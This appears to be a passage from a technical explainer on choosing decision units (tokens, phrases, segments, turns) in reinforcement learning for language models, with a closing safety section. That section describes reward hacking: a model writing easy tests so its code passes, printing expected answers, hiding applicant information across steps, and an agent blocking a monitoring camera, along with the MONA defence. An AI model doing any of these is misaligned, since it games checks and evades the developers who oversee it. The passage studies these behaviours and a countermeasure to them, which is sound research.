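Han and Hu distinguish how noisy an estimate is from what it estimates, two questions that these comparisons mix. The exact response ratio gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. Token ratios estimate the gradient of a *surrogate*, a substitute objective that takes prefixes and continuations from the sampling model. More samples reduce the noise in either estimate, but token ratios still estimate the surrogate's gradient. The two gradients are equal when the current model matches the sampling model.

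The surrogate also guarantees less. For small enough steps, it guarantees only that the new model is better than the one in the text-generating program. If rounding has made that model slightly worse than the one in the training program, an update can satisfy the guarantee and still make the trained model worse.

Clipping the ratios causes another problem, which depends on the unit. Suppose the reader gives every greeting a reward of 1, so the correct gradient is zero. If the learner clips token ratios to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, "Dear" gets 1.2 instead of 1.6 and "Hey" gets 0.8 instead of 0.4. The gradient for "Dear" over "Hey" becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the learner moves towards "Hey" even though both greetings earn the same reward.

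Subtracting the group's average reward removes this effect when each response has a single capped ratio. With token ratios, it doesn't always remove it, because the average reward changes along the response. The average is 0.25 at the prompt but 0.5 after "Dear", so subtracting 0.25 leaves a bias at the name. Han and Hu remove this bias by subtracting, at each prefix, the average of the weighted gradients over all possible next tokens, which is practical to compute because the sum covers only the vocabulary.

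## Is there a better unit than the token or the whole response?

Mathematically, a decision need not cover exactly one token or one whole response. Writers compose in bursts of several words, a mathematical solution has steps, and a conversation has turns. Reinforcement learning has a general theory of such intermediate units that predates modern language models.

### Actions that last several steps

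*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an *option* as a course of action that can last several steps. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of the paper's examples is opening a door, which can start wherever there is a door, follows a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

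If a learner chooses only among options and lets each one run to its end, the result is a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which actions can take different lengths of time. Sutton and colleagues prove this for any Markov decision process and any fixed set of options. The next decision comes only when the option ends, so the Bellman equation connects the endpoints and skips the states in between:

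$$V^*(s) = \max_{o}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma^k\, V^*(s')\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward accumulated while option $o$ runs, $k$ is the number of steps it takes, and $s'$ is the state in which it stops.

Options can speed up learning, but they can't raise the best achievable reward, because a policy that picks single actions can do just as well. A limited set of options can even lower it. Sutton and colleagues show both effects on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with ready-made options for walking to each hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of planning with these options were enough to find the best route from every cell, while two rounds with single steps gave correct values only for cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it reliably, so the program also needed single steps.

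For text, a token is an option that stops after one step, and a whole response is an option that stops at the end token. Options of intermediate length could include phrases that stop at a comma, reasoning steps that stop at a line break, and turns that stop when the model hands over to a user or a tool. A 600-token answer can be treated as 600 decisions over tokens, 120 over five-token phrases, 10 over 60-token reasoning steps, or one over the whole response.

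Most methods for language models borrow only part of this idea. The model still emits tokens, and the training program groups them into units, each with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. This avoids giving the model new actions, which would require enlarging its vocabulary and retraining it. The grouping changes only the training update, by determining where the program estimates values, which tokens share credit, and which probability ratios it clips together.

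### Longer units in training from human feedback

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies PPO to units of several tokens, called *macro actions*. Each macro action gets one advantage and one likelihood ratio. If macro actions are one token long, the method is ordinary PPO, and with unlimited length it approaches the bandit formulation.

They attribute the benefit to the shorter distance between an action and the reward. The distance matters because PPO's advantage formula multiplies later changes in predicted value by $\lambda$ once per decision. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change 50 tokens later counts for about 8% of its size ($0.95^{50}$). If five tokens make one decision, the same change is ten decisions away and counts for about 60%. Raising $\lambda$ has a similar effect without any grouping, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO did better with a higher $\lambda$.

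Macro actions also make clipping stricter. If five tokens each have a ratio of 1.05, none reaches a limit of 1.2 individually. As one macro action, their combined ratio is the product, 1.28, so the program clips all five.

Chai and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models on several tasks. On Reddit summaries, the 2-billion-parameter model needed 1,700 updates with their method to reach the reward it reached after 3,700 with ordinary PPO. Human judges preferred their method's summaries to PPO's 74% of the time for this model and 69% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model. On dialogue, the rates were only 52% and 56%. Each rate is based on 50 examples, so it could easily be off by 12 points, and the dialogue results are consistent with no difference.

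GPT-4 also favored the new method's summaries, at 78% and 86%, but it agreed with the human judges on only 58% and 64% of the pairs. Two judges who each favored the new method this often but otherwise chose independently would agree on about 64%. The programming results are more reliable because the test set has 5,000 problems and a program either passes or fails. The larger model's success rate on a single programming attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

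Where should a macro action end? Chai and colleagues compared four rules on the summaries:

- Fixed length: every unit has the same number of tokens.
- Random length: the program draws each length from 2, 3, 5 and 10.
- Grammar: a parser divides the text into phrases of at most five tokens.
- Perplexity: a unit ends when the next token would make it more surprising, on average, to the model.

All four did better than ordinary PPO. The fixed and random lengths earned the highest reward. GPT-4 rated the random lengths best on relevance, coherence and consistency, and cutting by perplexity best on fluency. The paper motivates macro actions with phrases such as "Big Apple", whose meaning a token-by-token learner might miss, but a fixed cut can easily separate "Big" from "Apple". If random cuts work about as well as grammatical ones, the gain probably comes from making fewer decisions rather than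 from where the cuts fall.

The grammar rule also doesn't define options in the strict sense, because the parser needs the complete text, whereas an option's stopping condition can depend only on what has happened so far. If later words determine where a unit began, they also determine which prefix supplies the baseline for an earlier word. A baseline that depends on the words under evaluation can bias the update.

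The best unit length depended on the task and on the judge. For summaries, treating the whole response as one unit gave the highest reward, but units of five tokens did best when GPT-4 was the judge. For dialogue, units of ten tokens gave the highest reward.

### Cutting a chain of reasoning at uncertain points

No fixed phrase length suits every part of a long reasoning text, so some researchers use the model's uncertainty to set the boundaries. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) computes the entropy at every token, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. It smooths these values and cuts the response at the peaks, with at least 64 tokens between cuts. Each segment gets one ratio, computed as in GSPO but over the segment instead of the whole response.

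Credit is also divided among the segments. Each one starts from the score of the whole response, and those with a higher average entropy get a larger share. A segment's share doesn't depend on its length, so if a 20-token segment and a 200-token segment have the same average entropy, each token in the shorter one has ten times the weight.

Lai-Dang and Shin trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In their main test, HISPO equaled or beat GRPO, its variant DAPO, and GSPO on five of six benchmarks. Some of these leads amount to only a few answers. On the 2025 AIME problems, HISPO scored 8.3% and GSPO 5.8%, a difference of six answers out of 240. When they sampled new answers from the same models, HISPO's average accuracy was 28.0% and GSPO's 27.8%, with a confidence interval for the difference from −1.5 to +2.0 points.

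The placement of the cuts mattered more than the choice between HISPO and GRPO. On three benchmarks, HISPO averaged 42.5% with a minimum spacing of 32 tokens, 43.6% with 64 and 41.2% with 128, while GRPO averaged 42.1%. Doubling the spacing from 64 to 128 tokens was therefore enough to put HISPO below GRPO. The HISPO paper acknowledges that nobody has yet compared its boundaries with fixed or random ones. Simple cuts did well in that comparison for macro actions.

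*ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses entropy, but its units don't have to be continuous. Tokens with similar entropy form a group, even if hundreds of other tokens lie between them. The tokens in a group share a ratio and a clipping limit, and the limit is wider for groups in which the model was less certain. A group isn't an option, because it has no beginning or end at which a decision could take place.

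They compared ESPO with GSPO and several token-level methods. The strongest of these was CISPO, which caps a token's ratio without dropping the token from the update. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Qwen3 model | GSPO (whole response) | CISPO (single tokens) | ESPO (entropy groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 20.9 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 4 billion | 33.0 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
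| 14 billion | 41.4 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 33.4 | 41.1 | 42.5 |

ESPO has the highest average in every row, but its lead over CISPO is 0.1 points in two of them. When Sheng and colleagues removed the grouping from the largest model's training, the average fell from 42.5 to 32.4, far below CISPO, which has no groups. The test therefore shows that the other parts of ESPO work badly without groups, but not that groups are better than tokens.

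### When someone else writes part of the text

A conversation is already divided into turns. Suppose a user asks for the opening of a letter without saying who it is for. As in the earlier example, the recipient is Anna 60% of the time and Bob 40%. The model can guess the name or ask who the letter is for. The user gives a reward of 1 for a greeting with the right name, or 0.9 if the model asked first. Guessing "Anna" earns 0.6 on average, so asking is better.

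A bandit learner that treats each reply as a complete episode can't learn this. The question contains no greeting, so it gets no reward, and the learner never credits it for the good greeting that follows. The bandit formulation assumes that the next prompt doesn't depend on the learner's action, but here the next prompt is the user's answer to the question.

Treating the whole conversation as one action doesn't quite work either, because the model didn't choose the user's words. The probability of the conversation in which the user answers "Anna" is

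$$\pi(\text{question} \mid x)\; P(\text{"Anna"} \mid x, \text{question})\; \pi(\text{greeting} \mid x, \text{question}, \text{"Anna"})$$

The middle factor comes from the user and doesn't contain the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient of the logarithm and cancels in the likelihood ratio between two versions of the model. A program can therefore still broadcast the final reward to every token the model wrote, as long as it leaves the user's tokens out of the update.

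Other parts of the sequence-level formulation fail or become harder to use. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty fails, as it did with the search tool. Estimating values from fresh continuations requires a simulated user, since a real one won't answer the same question repeatedly. Reusing old samples also gets harder because the mix of situations changes along with the model, as *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* points out. If the old model asked in 10% of conversations and the current one asks in 90%, greetings written after an answer appear in the old data only a ninth as often as they should. The likelihood ratio of the greeting alone doesn't correct for that.

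The option framework fits this case well. A turn starts when the model can write and stops when it hands over to the user or a tool, and the next state includes whatever they add. A turn's value is the expected final reward of the conversation after that turn. In the example, that is 0.9 for asking the question, 0.6 for guessing "Anna" and 0.4 for guessing "Bob". Only the model writes text within a turn, so the problem there is the same as for a single response, with the turn's value in place of the reader's reward.

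*ArCHer*, by Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), learns at the level of both turns and tokens. As Wen, Wan and colleagues describe it, one network estimates the value of complete turns, and REINFORCE uses that estimate to update the model's token choices within each turn. Learning across turns treats each turn as a single unit, but the language model still samples one token at a time, and the likelihood of a turn is still a product over its tokens.

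A simpler method keeps one reward for the whole conversation and uses turns only for the ratios. *Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions by calling other programs. Its unit is one turn, made up of some reasoning and the call that follows, so there is no need to guess where the boundaries are. Each turn gets one ratio, computed as in GSPO, and all turns count equally regardless of length.

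This method, GSsPO, beat GRPO in all eight comparisons and GSPO in seven, across four sets of questions, each tested with and without web search. On one set without search, GSsPO answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.3% for GSPO and 26.5% for GRPO. Most of its other leads over GSPO were between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. Its one loss to GSPO was on the same set with search, where GSPO scored 45.7% and GSsPO 43.5%.

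Kong and colleagues argue that GSPO's single signal can't separate good steps from bad ones. Their method can't either, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same score. In the letter example, a pointless question followed by a good greeting would earn as much credit as the greeting. The small gains are evidence about ratios and averaging, but they don't show whether scoring each turn separately would help.

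### Splitting one action into its tokens

Wen and colleagues moved toward smaller units, the opposite direction from macro actions. They started from agents that treat a complete command as one action and choose among about ten permitted commands, such as "Walk to kitchen", "Walk to coffee table" and "Walk to TV". An update that raises the probability of a whole command doesn't determine how much of the increase should go to "kitchen" and how much to "Walk", which all three commands share.

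Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition (POAD) estimates a value after every token, so a token gets credit when it changes the expected outcome. It discounts future reward between commands but not between tokens within the same command.

The POAD experiments covered a cooking game, simulated household tasks and data-science coding. In the first two, which used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME, a method that updates whole commands, and reached the same or a better final reward. A token-level version that discounted at every token did worse than POAD, and the gap was larger in the coding task, where a single action could run to 128 tokens. Removing the discount everywhere also hurt performance on the household task where this was tested, so the boundary between commands matters even when the learner assigns credit by token.

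In the household tasks, ArCHer came second to POAD on the harder one and did poorly on the easier one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tuning its several value networks together. When they removed its discounting within commands, it improved but still didn't catch up. Wen and colleagues developed a competing method, and their results use three runs per curve.

POAD splits actions into tokens and MA-RLHF merges tokens into larger units, yet each reports faster learning than the method it started from. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In a short command, the word that matters is easy to identify, and a value network can learn which rooms are useful. In a summary of dozens of words, the value of each prefix is hard to predict, so making fewer predictions reduces the errors that PPO propagates. The best unit for credit therefore depends on how finely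 the learner can estimate values in a given task.

### Why the boundary matters for safety

The choice of unit also determines which long plans training reinforces. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't want, and some hacks need several steps. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes. If programs pass easy tests 90% of the time and thorough ones 40%, ordinary reinforcement learning favors easy tests. Writing the tests earns no reward of its own, but the later reward reinforces it.

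*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, prevents this by changing what each step can earn. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner adjusts step $t$ to increase the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under MONA, it adjusts the step to increase only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for later ones. The overseer can look ahead, but the optimization can't. If the overseer gives thorough tests 1 and easy tests 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests, whatever happens to the program afterward.

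In one experiment on this kind of task, ordinary training taught a language model to write tests that were easy to satisfy, and MONA did not. In another two-step task, a model could hide information about a loan applicant in its summary and use it in its later decision. In a third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera that was supposed to monitor it. The researchers designed these small settings to contain a multi-step hack, so the experiments test the mechanism more than its value in ordinary use.

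MONA doesn't remove reward hacking within a step. The model could still write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. *MONA* presents this as trading multi-step hacks for single-step ones that are easier to address. An agent also has no reason to learn an opaque strategy across steps, since the overseer won't approve of something it can't follow.

The drawback of MONA is that the learner depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose each word of the letter to Anna is a step, and the approval is the change in the prefix's estimated value. In the earlier example of potential-based shaping, wrongly valuing "Hey" at 0.9 did no lasting harm, because the learner lost the 0.9 at the next word. Under MONA, that later loss doesn't affect the training of the first word, so the model learns to write "Hey", and the average reward falls to 0 instead of rising to 1. MONA also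 prevents the model from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize, just as it does with bad ones.

If writing the tests and writing the program were a single step, the reward for passing would again reinforce how the tests were written, and the hack would return. Shorter steps block more hacks but require more frequent approval, and an overseer approving single tokens would be judging words or parts of words.

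Cutting a response into segments doesn't provide this protection by itself. HISPO and GSsPO give every unit credit from the final reward, so a segment that sets up a later exploit still gets credit for it. The model also affects where their boundaries fall, because it influences where its uncertainty peaks and decides when to stop and call a tool. If a model can choose its own boundaries, it could write the tests and the program in one turn. To use MONA on this task, a developer has to end the step after the tests and have someone rate them before the model continues.
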